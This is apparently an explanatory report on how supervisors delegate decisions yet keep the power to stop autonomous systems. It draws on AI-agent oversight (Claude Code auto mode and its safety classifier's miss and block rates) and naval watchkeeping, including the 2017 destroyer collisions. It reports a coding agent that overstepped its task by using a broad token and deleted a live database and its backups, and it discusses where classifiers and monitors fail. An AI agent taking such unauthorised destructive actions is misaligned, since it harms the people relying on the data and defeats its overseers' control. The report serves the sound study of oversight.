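# Operator discretion and reserved stop authority in the supervision of autonomous systems

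## The problem of delegating decisions while keeping the power to stop them

Operator discretion is the range of decisions that whoever runs a system may make without asking first. Reserved stop authority is the right to halt the system or take it over, kept by whoever delegated those decisions. People who ran ships, railways and chemical plants worked out ways to combine the two long before computers. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text.

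Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, leaves research agents running overnight to work on its code and try to raise its test scores. By morning, they have finished changes ready for an engineer to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives this as an example of how customers use Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models edit files and run commands on a user's machines. An engineer who starts such an agent in the evening can supervise it in roughly three ways. She can make it ask before each command, but then it stops at the first question unless she stays up to answer. She can use auto mode, where a second AI model (a classifier) checks the riskier commands and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the company's systems. Or she can switch the checks off, as users do in a quarter of interactive sessions.

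People are bad at checking every step an autonomous system takes. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most of those are surely harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the tool. An engineer with her own data at stake might also do a good deal better than testers guarding a practice environment, but the gap is still very large.

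Letting agents act unchecked has also caused harm. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the live customer database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it unprompted. It used an access token meant for one limited job but with broad permissions at the company's cloud provider. The provider's system did not require confirmation, and the backups were stored on the same volume as the data.

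In both companies the agent is the **operator**, which makes the moment-to-moment decisions. The **supervisor** is the person or body that delegated those decisions and can stop or replace the operator, in this case the engineer or her company. **Discretion** covers what the operator may do without asking, which can differ from what it is able to do. The PocketOS agent's task was in the test environment, but its token gave it access to the live database. **Stop authority** is the recognised right to halt an action or take over, not the technical ability to do so. An engineer can have this authority even when she is at home with no way to reach the agent, while a cleaner who is able to unplug a server does not have it.

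The human-factors literature often uses "operator" for the person watching the machine, whom this report calls the supervisor. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), for instance, describes jobs in which automation leaves operators with very high responsibility and very little to do.

### Missed dangers and needless stops

A supervisor who can stop the operator can make two kinds of mistake. A missed danger is a harmful action that she could have stopped but did not, either by stepping in or by setting limits in advance. A needless stop is an intervention against an action that would have been harmless. Nobody at PocketOS could have stepped in during a single nine-second call, but the company missed the danger before the agent acted, because it could have issued a narrower token or required a confirmation step.

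Reducing one error tends to raise the other, and a small model shows why. Suppose the supervisor boils down everything she knows about a proposed action to one number, x, for how dangerous it looks, and stops every action for which x reaches a cut-off c. Then:

- missed-danger rate = probability that x < c, given that the action is dangerous
- needless-stop rate = probability that x ≥ c, given that the action is harmless

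If the operator lowers the cut-off c, she misses fewer dangers but makes more needless stops. Raising it has the opposite effect. She can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, which takes better information or more skill.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often an early version of its two-stage classifier blocked harmless actions and missed dangerous ones. The first stage, a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The slower second stage reviews only the actions the filter blocked, so it can release them but can't catch any the filter missed. With both stages running, the share of harmless actions blocked fell to 0.4%, and the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%. The second stage does more than shift the cut-off, because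 it also reasons at more length. This is presumably why the first rate fell about twentyfold while the second rose less than threefold. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions.

One of the two percentages is also a share of dangerous actions, while the other is a share of harmless ones. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the fast filter alone would catch about nine of them and block some 850 harmless actions. The full system would catch about eight and block 40 harmless actions. Whether catching one more dangerous action justifies about 800 more interruptions depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

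More information does not always help. When Anthropic let the classifier read the agent's messages and the results its tools returned, it did worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the agent's framing biased its judgement. When the classifier saw only the commands and not the user's requests, it missed less overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up" some work as consent to a destructive step that the user never named. A supervisor who is unclear about how much discretion the operator has will make this kind of mistake however well she understands the hazard.

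### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for how closely a person supervises a machine refer to a loop in which a system observes, decides, acts and observes again. The debate over autonomous weapons did much to spread these terms. Human Rights Watch, in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), weapons that select targets and fire while a person can override them (human on the loop), and weapons that select targets and fire with no human input (human out of the loop).

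These positions correspond loosely to three working arrangements. Under **approval before action**, the operator proposes an action and takes it only if the supervisor agrees, so she is in the loop. Under **command by negation**, the operator announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless the supervisor forbids it, so she is on the loop. Under **report after action**, the operator acts first and the supervisor reviews the record later, so she is out of the loop during the action.

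The match for command by negation is the loosest. A person on the loop can override the machine, but the definition doesn't require the machine to warn her first, and without a warning her override may come too late to be useful. Older scales of automation are more precise on this point. They go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten levels run from a human who does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer, to a computer that does everything and decides whether to tell anyone. All three arrangements fall in the middle of the scale, and at level 6 the computer must tell the human in plenty of time to stop the action.

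| Arrangement | Supervisor's position | Sheridan and Verplank's level |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | In the loop | 5: computer acts if the human approves |
| Command by negation | On the loop | 6: computer gives the human time to stop it |
| Report after action | Out of the loop until the review | 7: computer does the job, then informs the human |

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reprint the scale and collect criticisms that it lacks proper guidance on how to apply it in a given setting, has little empirical validation, and ignores changes of level during an operation. Sheridan himself later described it as a rudimentary way of thinking about machines and human roles, not as a guideline. The main mistake for a designer is to assign one level to a whole system, because the level depends on the kind of action. In auto mode, for example, Claude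 Code reads files and edits the user's project without any check, while most other commands go through the classifier. The level also depends on the user. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, which amounts to moving from in the loop to on the loop.

The labels also describe a person's role on paper, which may differ from her control in practice. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. The US military uses different categories. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), points out that the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons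 that a human supervises. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that no agreed international definition exists. Anyone who reads that a system has "a human on the loop" still has to find out what that human sees and how long she has to intervene.

None of the three arrangements works well for an agent that runs for hours. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the example of a research-group lead whose AI agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour, drafting replies, declining requests and scheduling meetings. If she approves each item, she gains almost nothing by delegating. If she reviews the overall pattern occasionally, she may learn only after the harm is done that the agent has been careless with unpublished results. Baum and colleagues propose that she also write down beforehand the rules and values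 the agent must work within, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. This supplements the other arrangements, since the written conditions determine when she steps in. It assumes that she can foresee what will matter and that the agent interprets her rules as she meant them.

### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies tend to require "human oversight" without specifying whether the human must be able to prevent anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control. Control is operational, takes place before or while the system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight can help prevent harm only by triggering some control.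 An alarm that flags odd behaviour, for example, is oversight, and it can't prevent harm unless someone is able to block the action.

On this reading, approval before action is control, provided the person approving exercises real judgement. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely approves a computed decision adds only a "veneer" of oversight to an automated process. Command by negation combines oversight and control, since the supervisor watches the system and can forbid its actions. Report after action is oversight alone, which is often enough if someone can undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer. It would have been little use to PocketOS, because the company's most recent restore point was months old.

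The distinction between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line. The inspector oversees the system from outside if it consists of the production line alone, but the inspection is one of the system's controls if the inspector is included. They accept either description as long as the company documents which risk the inspection addresses and how it could fail. They also hold that neither control nor oversight will be adequate for some systems, because some act faster than a person can react and others, such as agents that change complex software, have effects that even the developers often can't foresee.

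### Four questions about any stop

A stop is narrower than either of these. It is a last resort for when the ordinary safeguards have failed, and it need not involve a human. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that a stop is an institutional arrangement that includes a piece of equipment, the red button, and that legislators have wrongly treated it as the equipment alone. He asks four questions about any such arrangement.

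1. **What can be stopped?** This covers where, how quickly, and with what side effects. An AI model only emits requests, and an ordinary program carries them out, so a supervisor can halt an agent by revoking that program's credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces.
2. **Who may stop it?** Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stop worked perfectly and the wrong person used it.
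3. **What evidence justifies stopping?** This is the cut-off from the two-errors model, written down as a rule.
4. **Whose knowledge counts?** Someone has to judge whether the evidence is there, and others may want to contest that judgement.

The rules for stopping an escalator are simple. The button halts the steps, anyone may press it, a trapped passenger is reason enough, and any bystander can see when someone is trapped. For an advanced AI model, people can disagree about what a stop should do, who may order it, what justifies it, and what counts as evidence, or at least about most of these. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic had the means to cut access. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe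 deployments, but only through a proper statutory process. It also argued that the weakness was narrow, already known, and no proof of harm. Both sides knew of the same flaw, but they disagreed about whether it was sufficient evidence and who should make the final decision.

Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nothing stopped the system. A database of harms will contain few cases where someone stopped the system in time, so the figure doesn't show how often stops work in general. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of case. With fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to stop the system but no clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the means were mostly missing. Designers therefore need to supply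 both a way to stop the system and a rule about who may use it.

### When the supervisor also has a supervisor

Many real arrangements have two tiers, unlike the single operator and supervisor discussed so far, with a human operator using a machine under a superior who keeps the final power to stop it. The engineer with the overnight agent supervises it, but she is also an operator under her company, whose administrators can set the mode Claude Code starts in or disable auto mode for everyone. Weapons policy has the same tiers. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that the US rules place duties of care both on the commanders who authorise or direct the use of autonomous weapons and on the people who operate them.

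The upper tier usually sees less and has less precise tools. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. A superior who wants a more precise stop must arrange it in advance with the people who run the machine. Navies have long experience with this problem, because the officer who directs a warship during a watch serves under a captain who can take back control at any moment.

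## How a warship's captain delegates the watch and can take it back

A warship under way needs someone in charge at all times, and the captain has to sleep. The crew therefore works in watches, normally of four hours, and during each watch an officer of the deck runs the ship from the bridge on the captain's behalf. The officer is the operator in this arrangement, and the captain, who may be asleep, is the supervisor. Merchant crews, who call their captain the master, follow an international code that divides the work in much the same way.

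### Who may take the watch

The manual *Standard Organization and Regulations of the U.S. Navy* (U.S. Navy, 2012) allows the captain of any Navy ship to put any commissioned or warrant officer she considers qualified in charge of a watch, except specialists such as doctors and chaplains. Watchstanders must have enough training before their first assignment and may not take on other duties that could distract them.

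The officers the captain picks for the watch are mostly junior. Kyle Turner, then a Navy lieutenant, studied the written orders that captains give them. His *Commanding Officer's Standing Orders* (2006) describes four tiers of officers on a medium-sized warship: the captain, an executive officer who is second in command, four or five department heads, and the division officers at the bottom. Most officers of the deck are division officers in their first or second tour at sea. On watch, though, they skip the two tiers in between and deal directly with the captain about the ship's safety. Turner thinks the arrangement depends on this direct line, because without it the officer would be responsible for the ship but have no quick way to get a decision about it.

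### Standing orders and night orders

When a captain takes command, she issues standing orders, which are lasting written instructions on how to run the watch and when to call her. They usually open with a page or two on her general approach (one captain advises, "Always have a 'Plan B'"), followed by numbered orders for particular situations. Night orders add instructions for a single night. On the research ship covered by the University of Washington's *Master's Standing Orders*, an officer must satisfy himself about both sets of orders before he takes over the watch.

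Turner interviewed three captains and eight officers of the deck aboard three ships, two of them cruisers or destroyers and one an amphibious landing ship. He asked open questions, transcribed the answers and sorted them into themes. He knew of no earlier research on standing orders. The sample was small, he didn't observe anyone at work, and he drew partly on his own experience on the bridge. His study is good evidence of how officers understand standing orders, but it can't show whether the orders prevent accidents.

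Turner found that a captain uses standing orders to reserve power by listing the decisions she wants to make herself, and that her instructions become more specific as the situation becomes more dangerous. She delegates power mostly "by omission", since the officer of the deck may decide whatever she leaves out. The captains he interviewed wanted a balance between reserving power and delegating it. They could not be on the bridge all day and night, and one said he never wanted an officer "just to be a robot". They expected officers to follow the criteria for calling the captain to the letter, but to treat much of the rest as a starting point for their own judgement.

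Turner also separates permissions from notifications. An officer needs the captain's permission for an act that could injure someone, such as lowering a boat with people in it. For other events he only has to tell her, sometimes afterwards. Reports of approaching ships fall in between. The officer says how close the other vessel will come, and the captain decides whether she is comfortable with how he is handling it. One set of standing orders can therefore contain all three arrangements for supervising an operator.

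| What the captain wants | Example | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| To be asked first | Launching a small boat | Approval before action |
| To hear in time to object | Another ship will pass close by, and the officer reports what he intends to do | Command by negation |
| To hear afterwards | The next officer has taken over the watch | Report after action |

Delegating by omission keeps the orders short, but an officer who finds nothing in them about a situation can't tell whether the captain meant to leave it to him or never thought of it. Turner does not discuss this weakness. People who write guidance for AI agents have the same difficulty. At sea, the usual remedy is a catch-all order to call the captain whenever in doubt.

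An officer's discretion also depends on how the captain reacts to being called. One officer served under a captain who wanted to hear about the smallest details, including many that his orders did not mention. The next captain's written orders were almost the same, but he told officers off for calling about anything outside them. He was trying to make his officers decide for themselves, and he may well have succeeded, but a junior officer just told off for an unnecessary call could also hesitate to make a necessary one.

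Captains rarely write their orders from scratch. All three of Turner's captains had kept their predecessors' orders largely intact, partly because the crew had already trained on them. The inherited orders preserve lessons from old accidents, and one officer described them as "written in blood". They also preserve rules that have lost some of their purpose. Most captains still want a call when the barometer drops by a set amount, although forecasts now give far more warning of a storm. Captains also draw on their own experience. One who had once lost control of his ship's steering wrote stricter instructions on steering failures than most of his colleagues.

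### The relief, the deck and the conn

Officers hand over the watch in a fixed sequence of steps. The relieving officer comes up about half an hour early and reads the logs for the period since he last stood watch. He gets permission to relieve and reports that he is ready. The officer on watch briefs him on orders not yet carried out, faulty equipment and anything about to happen. When the relieving officer is satisfied that he knows what he needs to know, he says, "I relieve you." Responsibility passes at that moment, and the other officer replies, "I stand relieved." The new officer then reports the change to whoever gave permission for it.

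Crews handle emergencies less well during a changeover, so the Navy's manual forbids two key people in the same watch area from handing over at the same time. It also instructs the relieving officer to refuse the watch if something is wrong, until the captain or another competent authority has given guidance. Under the merchant code, reprinted in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), the outgoing officer must not hand over to someone he believes is unfit, and he must tell the master. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the relief waits until the manoeuvre is over. Either officer can therefore block the transfer, and the outgoing officer keeps the watch until the problem is resolved.

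The officers exchange **the deck**, meaning charge of the ship and of everyone on watch. **The conn** is the narrower right to give rudder and engine orders. Only one person should hold it at a time, because a helmsman who hears conflicting orders has to guess which to obey. The officer of the deck often leaves the conn to a conning officer, usually someone still in training. The conning officer speaks the orders, a helmsman steers, and a lee helmsman sets the engine speed. The officer of the deck is therefore an operator under the captain and also supervises another operator, the conning officer.

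### When the officer must call

The merchant code lists ten circumstances in which the watch officer must notify the master immediately. Some are easy to recognise, such as a breakdown of the steering gear or a landmark that fails to appear by the expected time. Others depend on the officer's judgement, such as whether the movements of other ships are "causing concern". The last item covers any other emergency and any situation in which the officer is in doubt.

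Each US Navy captain also chooses a distance and wants to be told about any vessel whose closest point of approach is less than that. The closest point of approach is how near the vessel will come if both ships hold their course and speed, and watch officers work it out using radar and their own eyes. This rule does not depend on whether the officer feels worried, which helps because an officer who has misread a situation will probably feel fine about it.

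Captains also prescribe the wording of these contact reports. One told Turner that the standard format let him "paint the mental picture" of a ship he could not see, and that a report in the wrong order confused him because he was expecting different information next. A call in this format alerts the captain and gives her enough information to make a decision from her cabin.

The criteria for calling the master need to be checked against the limits they protect. The University of Washington's orders forbid the research ship to enter ice that covers more than three-tenths of the water, but they require a call about ice concentration only when coverage rises above four-tenths. Other clauses, such as the duty to call when ice is first sighted, would probably bring the master to the bridge sooner. Still, an officer who relied on the concentration figures alone could cross the limit before he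 had to call.

Under the merchant code, the officer must act immediately when the ship's safety requires it, even if he has not yet reached the master. Turner's captains wanted the same. If an unlit ship appears at the last minute, the officer should turn first and call afterwards, even if he would normally report that turn beforehand.

### How the captain takes control

The captain can take the deck, the conn or both. She normally announces this by saying "I have the conn," but by custom, giving the helmsman an order also counts as taking the conn. The conning officer then calls out that the captain has the conn, so that everyone on the bridge knows whom to obey, and the change goes into the log.

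A captain does not take over the watch just by being on the bridge. Under the merchant code, the watch officer remains responsible until the master has specifically told him that she has taken over and both of them understand this. The University of Washington's orders contain a similar rule. A captain comes to the bridge for many reasons, such as to look at the weather or see how a new officer copes. If control passed to her whenever she walked in, she could never watch an officer work without relieving him, and each might assume that the other was dealing with a tanker ahead. Requiring an explicit takeover prevents both problems, provided the captain sticks to it. If she makes suggestions without taking over, she leaves the officer unsure whether they are advice or orders.

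Under the Navy's manual, a few other people have limited power to intervene. The captain may appoint a command duty officer, someone eligible for command at sea, to oversee the officer of the deck. If the captain has authorised it in writing, the command duty officer may relieve the officer of the deck to keep the ship safe, but must inform the captain immediately. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and defence from a separate room, may also direct the officer of the deck to manoeuvre, if the captain has allowed it. If the officer of the deck thinks such a direction could put the ship in immediate danger, he must refuse it and tell the captain at once.

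### Why the captain stays responsible

Article 0802 of US Navy Regulations makes a captain's responsibility for her command absolute unless a competent authority relieves her of it or the regulations provide otherwise. She may delegate authority, but doing so "shall in no way relieve" her of responsibility for the safety of the whole command. The officer of the deck is also accountable. If he fails to call her when he should, they share the blame for what follows.

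The rule gives the captain a strong reason to delegate carefully. If she could hand over the blame along with the watch, she would have less to lose by qualifying a weak officer or giving vague orders. But a captain who is held responsible for everything may also be tempted to make every decision herself. The detail-minded captain in Turner's study was perhaps responding sensibly to his incentives.

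The same article covers the captain's conduct toward her own superiors. She may depart from their orders, but she does so on her own responsibility and must immediately report the circumstances to the officer who gave the orders.

### Command by negation between ships

US naval doctrine extends command by negation to groups of ships. A subordinate commander reports his plan with the label "UNODIR" ("unless otherwise directed") and keeps sending information while he acts, so his superior can still step in.

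The practice began aboard individual ships, where a captain could easily see and talk to her officers. Fleets were slower to adopt it. For centuries, the officer commanding a group of ships had coordinated them centrally, partly because signals were too poor for ships to act independently and still work together. Central coordination became impractical in the 1970s and 1980s. Warfare had become too fast for one person to direct every ship's response in time, and satellites, airborne radar and underwater listening networks were supplying more information than one commander could absorb.

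Better communications were also a large part of the solution, because a superior can veto a plan only if it reaches her in time. The Navy developed composite warfare doctrine, in which the overall commander delegates areas such as air defence or anti-submarine warfare to separate commanders and intervenes by exception. According to the Navy's 2012 manual, everyone who stands watch outside the engine rooms needs to know the doctrine, since ships may operate under it whenever they join a carrier group or similar force.

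The same communications can undermine the arrangement, because a superior who sees everything her subordinates see may start directing them again. They then wait for her orders and lose the speed they were supposed to gain. The opposite risk is that a subordinate takes an action that makes good tactical sense for one ship but starts a wider fight the superior was trying to avoid.

Mission command, which grew out of the German army's tradition of *Auftragstaktik*, also gives subordinates wide discretion. The superior explains what she wants to achieve and why, and the subordinate works out how and can change the plan when circumstances change, without announcing each step. Mission command can therefore work when the radio is broken, but it depends on the subordinate understanding the purpose. Command by negation gives the superior a chance to catch a misunderstanding before it does harm, but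 only while messages get through and she pays attention to them. A commander can use both by explaining her purpose beforehand and asking to hear about certain actions as they come up.

The weakness of command by negation is that the subordinate takes silence as consent, when the superior may never have received the message. David Marquet, who took command of the nuclear submarine USS Santa Fe in 1999, describes a practice that addresses this in his book *Turn the Ship Around!* (2012), along with the drill that led him to it. During the drill, he ordered a speed setting that did not exist on the submarine's backup motor. The officer of the deck knew this but passed the order on anyway, because the captain had given it. Marquet concluded that his crew were too used to obeying, and that he did not know this submarine well enough for obedience to be safe.

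The captain asked his officers to stop requesting permission and to announce their intentions instead: "Captain, I intend to submerge the ship." If he was satisfied, he answered, "Very well." At first he often had questions, so officers learned to anticipate them and to explain why the action was safe and appropriate when they announced it. He kept the order to fire weapons for himself.

The "Very well" confirms that the captain has heard, which silence can't do. It also brings the practice close to approval before action, since an officer who always waits for the reply is in effect asking permission. The main difference is that the officer has to think the decision through before he speaks. Marquet credits this and other changes with turning one of the fleet's worst-performing submarines into one of its best. This is one commander's account of his own success, with no comparison submarine,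 so it illustrates how the practice can work but is weak evidence of how much of the improvement it caused.

### USS Fitzgerald: the captain whom nobody called

In the summer of 2017, two US destroyers collided with merchant ships within ten weeks of each other, and 17 sailors died. The accidents exposed different faults. The officer of the deck on USS Fitzgerald did not call the captain, while the captain of USS John S. McCain was on the bridge when his ship collided.

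Fitzgerald left Yokosuka in Japan on June 16 and spent a long day training. The captain left the bridge at 11 p.m., and the executive officer followed a few minutes later. The captain's standing orders required a report when other vessels passed within three nautical miles. The timeline in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* lists five points between 11:50 p.m. and 1:08 a.m. at which the bridge team should have reported to him and did not. At the last of them, the destroyer crossed about 650 yards in front of another ship. The bridge team did contact the captain once, at 12:34 a.m., when four vessels were passing as close as 1,500 yards.

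The container ship ACX Crystal was then approaching from the right, and under the international collision rules Fitzgerald had to keep clear of it. The last ten minutes went as follows:

- **1:20 a.m.** The junior officer of the deck reported that Crystal would cross Fitzgerald's path. The officer of the deck still expected it to pass 1,500 yards away.
- **1:22.** The junior officer recommended slowing down. The officer of the deck replied that this would complicate the picture of surrounding traffic.
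- **1:25.** Crystal was three nautical miles away and closing fast. Again nobody called the captain.
- **1:27.** The officer of the deck ordered a turn to the right, cancelled it within a minute, and then ordered full speed and a rapid turn to the left. The helm did not respond to these orders.
- **1:29.** A more senior sailor took the helm and carried them out.
- **1:30.** Crystal struck Fitzgerald's right side.

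Seven sailors drowned in a sleeping compartment that flooded in about a minute. The bow also tore open the captain's cabin, and his crew had to break down the door to rescue him.

From his cabin, the captain could not tell whether the night was quiet or his officers had stopped reporting. The single call at 12:34 may have reassured him that they were calling when they should. A supervisor who hears only about exceptions always has this problem, unless she sometimes checks for herself or also receives routine reports.

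In the Hudson Institute's *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries*, a former captain of a very similar ship blamed the officer's repeated failure to make required reports. The Navy also faulted the ship's senior leaders for being absent when their experience would have helped, in a statement quoted in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report on Preventable USS Fitzgerald*. The first criticism suggests making sure that officers call the captain, while the second suggests that a captain should not depend on calls at all in heavy traffic.

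The Navy's findings give reason to doubt that either remedy would have been enough. Fitzgerald's officers did not know the collision rules well, and the watch team did not understand the basics of radar. Lookouts were watching only the left side, while the danger came from the right. Some team members noticed mistakes that night but did not speak up forcefully. The ship had nearly collided with another vessel in mid-May, but its leaders made no effort to find out why and did not know how far the crew's daily standards had slipped. The delegation had gone wrong well before anyone failed to call the captain, because the team was not ready for the watch.

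### USS John S. McCain: confusion over who had the steering

McCain was approaching Singapore before dawn on August 21, through one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. The captain had been on the bridge since 1:15 a.m. and the executive officer since 4:30, so nobody needed to call either of them.

At 5:19, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while adjusting the engine throttles. He ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and the lee helmsman, sitting beside him, to take over the throttles. The order was sensible, but the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helmsman's station as well. No one realised this, so when the helmsman found that his wheel did nothing, he reported that he had lost steering.

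The rudder had been set slightly to the right to hold the course. The transfer centred it, and the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the two throttles were not linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller shaft. The right shaft kept turning at the speed for 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which pushed the ship further left and into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The crew regained control from a backup station at the stern about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid a collision that killed ten sailors.

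The U.S. Navy found that the steering had worked throughout, but the crew had lost track of which station controlled it. When one officer relieves another, both say so aloud, and the bridge hears it. Here, control of the rudder moved from one console to another without such an exchange, and the two men at the consoles had different ideas of who was steering. No one questioned the captain's authority over the ship, but he and his crew had misunderstood the state of the equipment that his orders depended on.

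The investigators gave similar causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board named three in the title of *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The Navy's summary, carried in SAFETY4SEA's *US Navy lack of compliance lead to warships collisions*, added complacency and over-confidence, and singled out the crew's poor knowledge of the control console. The timing of the watch made things harder because the ship entered the channel at 5:20, but the specialist team the Navy uses for narrow channels was not due on station until 6:00.

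McCain also shows that intervening carries its own risks. The captain spotted a real problem and acted on it, but his order set off the confusion because it changed the division of work in heavy traffic among people who did not know the console well. He was right to help the helmsman, but he might have done better to slow the ship first, or to make the change before entering the busy water.

### What the arrangement depends on

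A captain can safely leave the bridge only if several conditions hold at once, and doing well on one does not make up for missing another.

1. **Known limits.** The officer knows which decisions are his, which are the captain's, and which he may take as long as he tells her. Her reactions to his calls agree with what she wrote.
2. **Time to intervene.** After the officer calls, the captain has time to wake, understand the situation and change the outcome. Crystal was about five and a half minutes from impact when it came within three miles of Fitzgerald, which is not long for someone asleep in his cabin.
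3. **An operator who calls.** The officer recognises the listed situations and reports them, even when he feels confident or expects the captain to be annoyed.
4. **An attentive supervisor.** The captain takes in what she hears and notices when she is hearing too little. This includes keeping an eye on the crew's standards between emergencies.
5. **Willingness to intervene.** She is prepared to overrule an officer when she isn't certain that he is wrong, and to accept that some of her interventions will turn out to be needless.
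6. **An operator who yields.** When the captain takes the conn, the officer gives it up at once and everyone knows that she has it. The controls also have to follow, so that her orders actually reach the rudder and engines.
7. **Proven competence.** The officer and his team have shown that they can do the job, with this equipment and in conditions like these. A qualification earned earlier is weaker evidence once the crew, the ship or the task has changed.

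## Deciding what the operator may do alone, must announce or must ask about

Captains decide what their officers may do alone based on experience and on inherited orders that reflect lessons from past accidents. Someone who delegates work to an AI agent rarely has either, so she needs a procedure she can work through on paper before the agent starts. For each kind of action, she uses it to decide whether the agent asks first, announces what it is about to do, or acts and leaves a record.

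### How to sort the actions

She should list actions by their effect rather than by the tool the agent uses, because "send an email" covers both reminding a colleague and leaking the payroll. Anthropic gives the example of an agent uploading code, which is routine if the code goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one. She then considers the consequence, reversibility, speed and familiarity of each action.

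Consequence means the worst harm the action could plausibly do and who would suffer it. An action that affects people who never agreed to the delegation, such as another passenger on a booking, deserves more caution than one that affects only the supervisor.

An action's reversibility depends on whether someone could undo it, how long that would take, and whether anyone would notice that it needed undoing. Undoing one effect may leave another in place. As Shi and DiFranzo point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an engineer can roll back a code change, but a message the agent sent stays public.

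The supervisor compares how soon an action takes effect after it is announced with how long she needs to read the announcement, think and answer. She also considers what would be lost by waiting.

Familiarity is how well the operator knows this particular situation. It is high when an agent deletes a temporary file it made ten minutes ago, and low when an agent searches for "my job" and picks the closest name, because the agent is guessing.

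She can then assign each action by going down these rules and stopping at the first that fits:

1. If the list does not cover the action, the operator asks first.
2. If the action could do serious harm that nobody could undo, the operator asks first.
3. If it could do serious harm that someone could undo at a cost, the operator announces it and proceeds unless she forbids it. This applies only if she reliably has time to object. Otherwise the operator asks.
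4. If the harm would be small or cheap to undo, the operator acts and reports afterwards.

When the operator is on unfamiliar ground, the action moves one class closer to asking. For a small firm's office agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Reason | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply and leave it unsent | Nobody outside the firm sees it | Report after action |
| Pay a regular supplier's usual invoice | Modest sum, known payee | Report after action |
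| Move next week's client meeting | Awkward to reverse, but the owner has hours to object | Command by negation |
| Pay a supplier whose bank details have changed | The money may be gone for good, and the payee is in effect new | Approval before action |
| Delete old client records | Nobody could restore them | Approval before action |

A points system that added up the four answers would be worse, because a good score on familiarity could cancel out a bad one on reversibility. For example, an agent that had correctly deleted a thousand databases would be allowed to delete the next one without asking. The first rule also reverses the naval practice of delegating whatever the standing orders leave out. That practice relies on officers who share years of training with their captain.

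The rules don't work when an action is serious and there is no time to ask, so the supervisor has to decide beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows a model from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about treatment they may later be unable to discuss. Her "advance control directive" would record decisions in advance for military systems that act too fast for live supervision, too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or in numbers too large to supervise. The people who sign it would first watch the system in simulation, with fast operations slowed down and slow ones sped up. Devitt doesn't test the method, but the idea also applies to ordinary work. For example, a firm could authorise its agent to disconnect a server as soon as it detects an intruder copying customer data, since the firm can reconnect the server but can't undo the copying.

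Public descriptions of agents rarely explain where the agent has to stop. Shi and DiFranzo audited 46 research papers and 17 other documents about agents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these 63 documents, 40 clearly showed which tools the agent could use, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were, and only two clearly showed the means of recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so typical product descriptions may be even vaguer. Agents may have checkpoints that these documents don't disclose, but a buyer who wants to know whether an agent asks before it pays or only after will often have to find out for herself.

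### What silence tells the operator

Under command by negation, the worth of a supervisor's silence depends on whether she could have objected. Let p be the chance that she would forbid an announced action if she understood it, and q the chance that she receives the announcement, understands it and has time to answer. If she always objects when she can, then:

- chance that she would have forbidden the action, given silence = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

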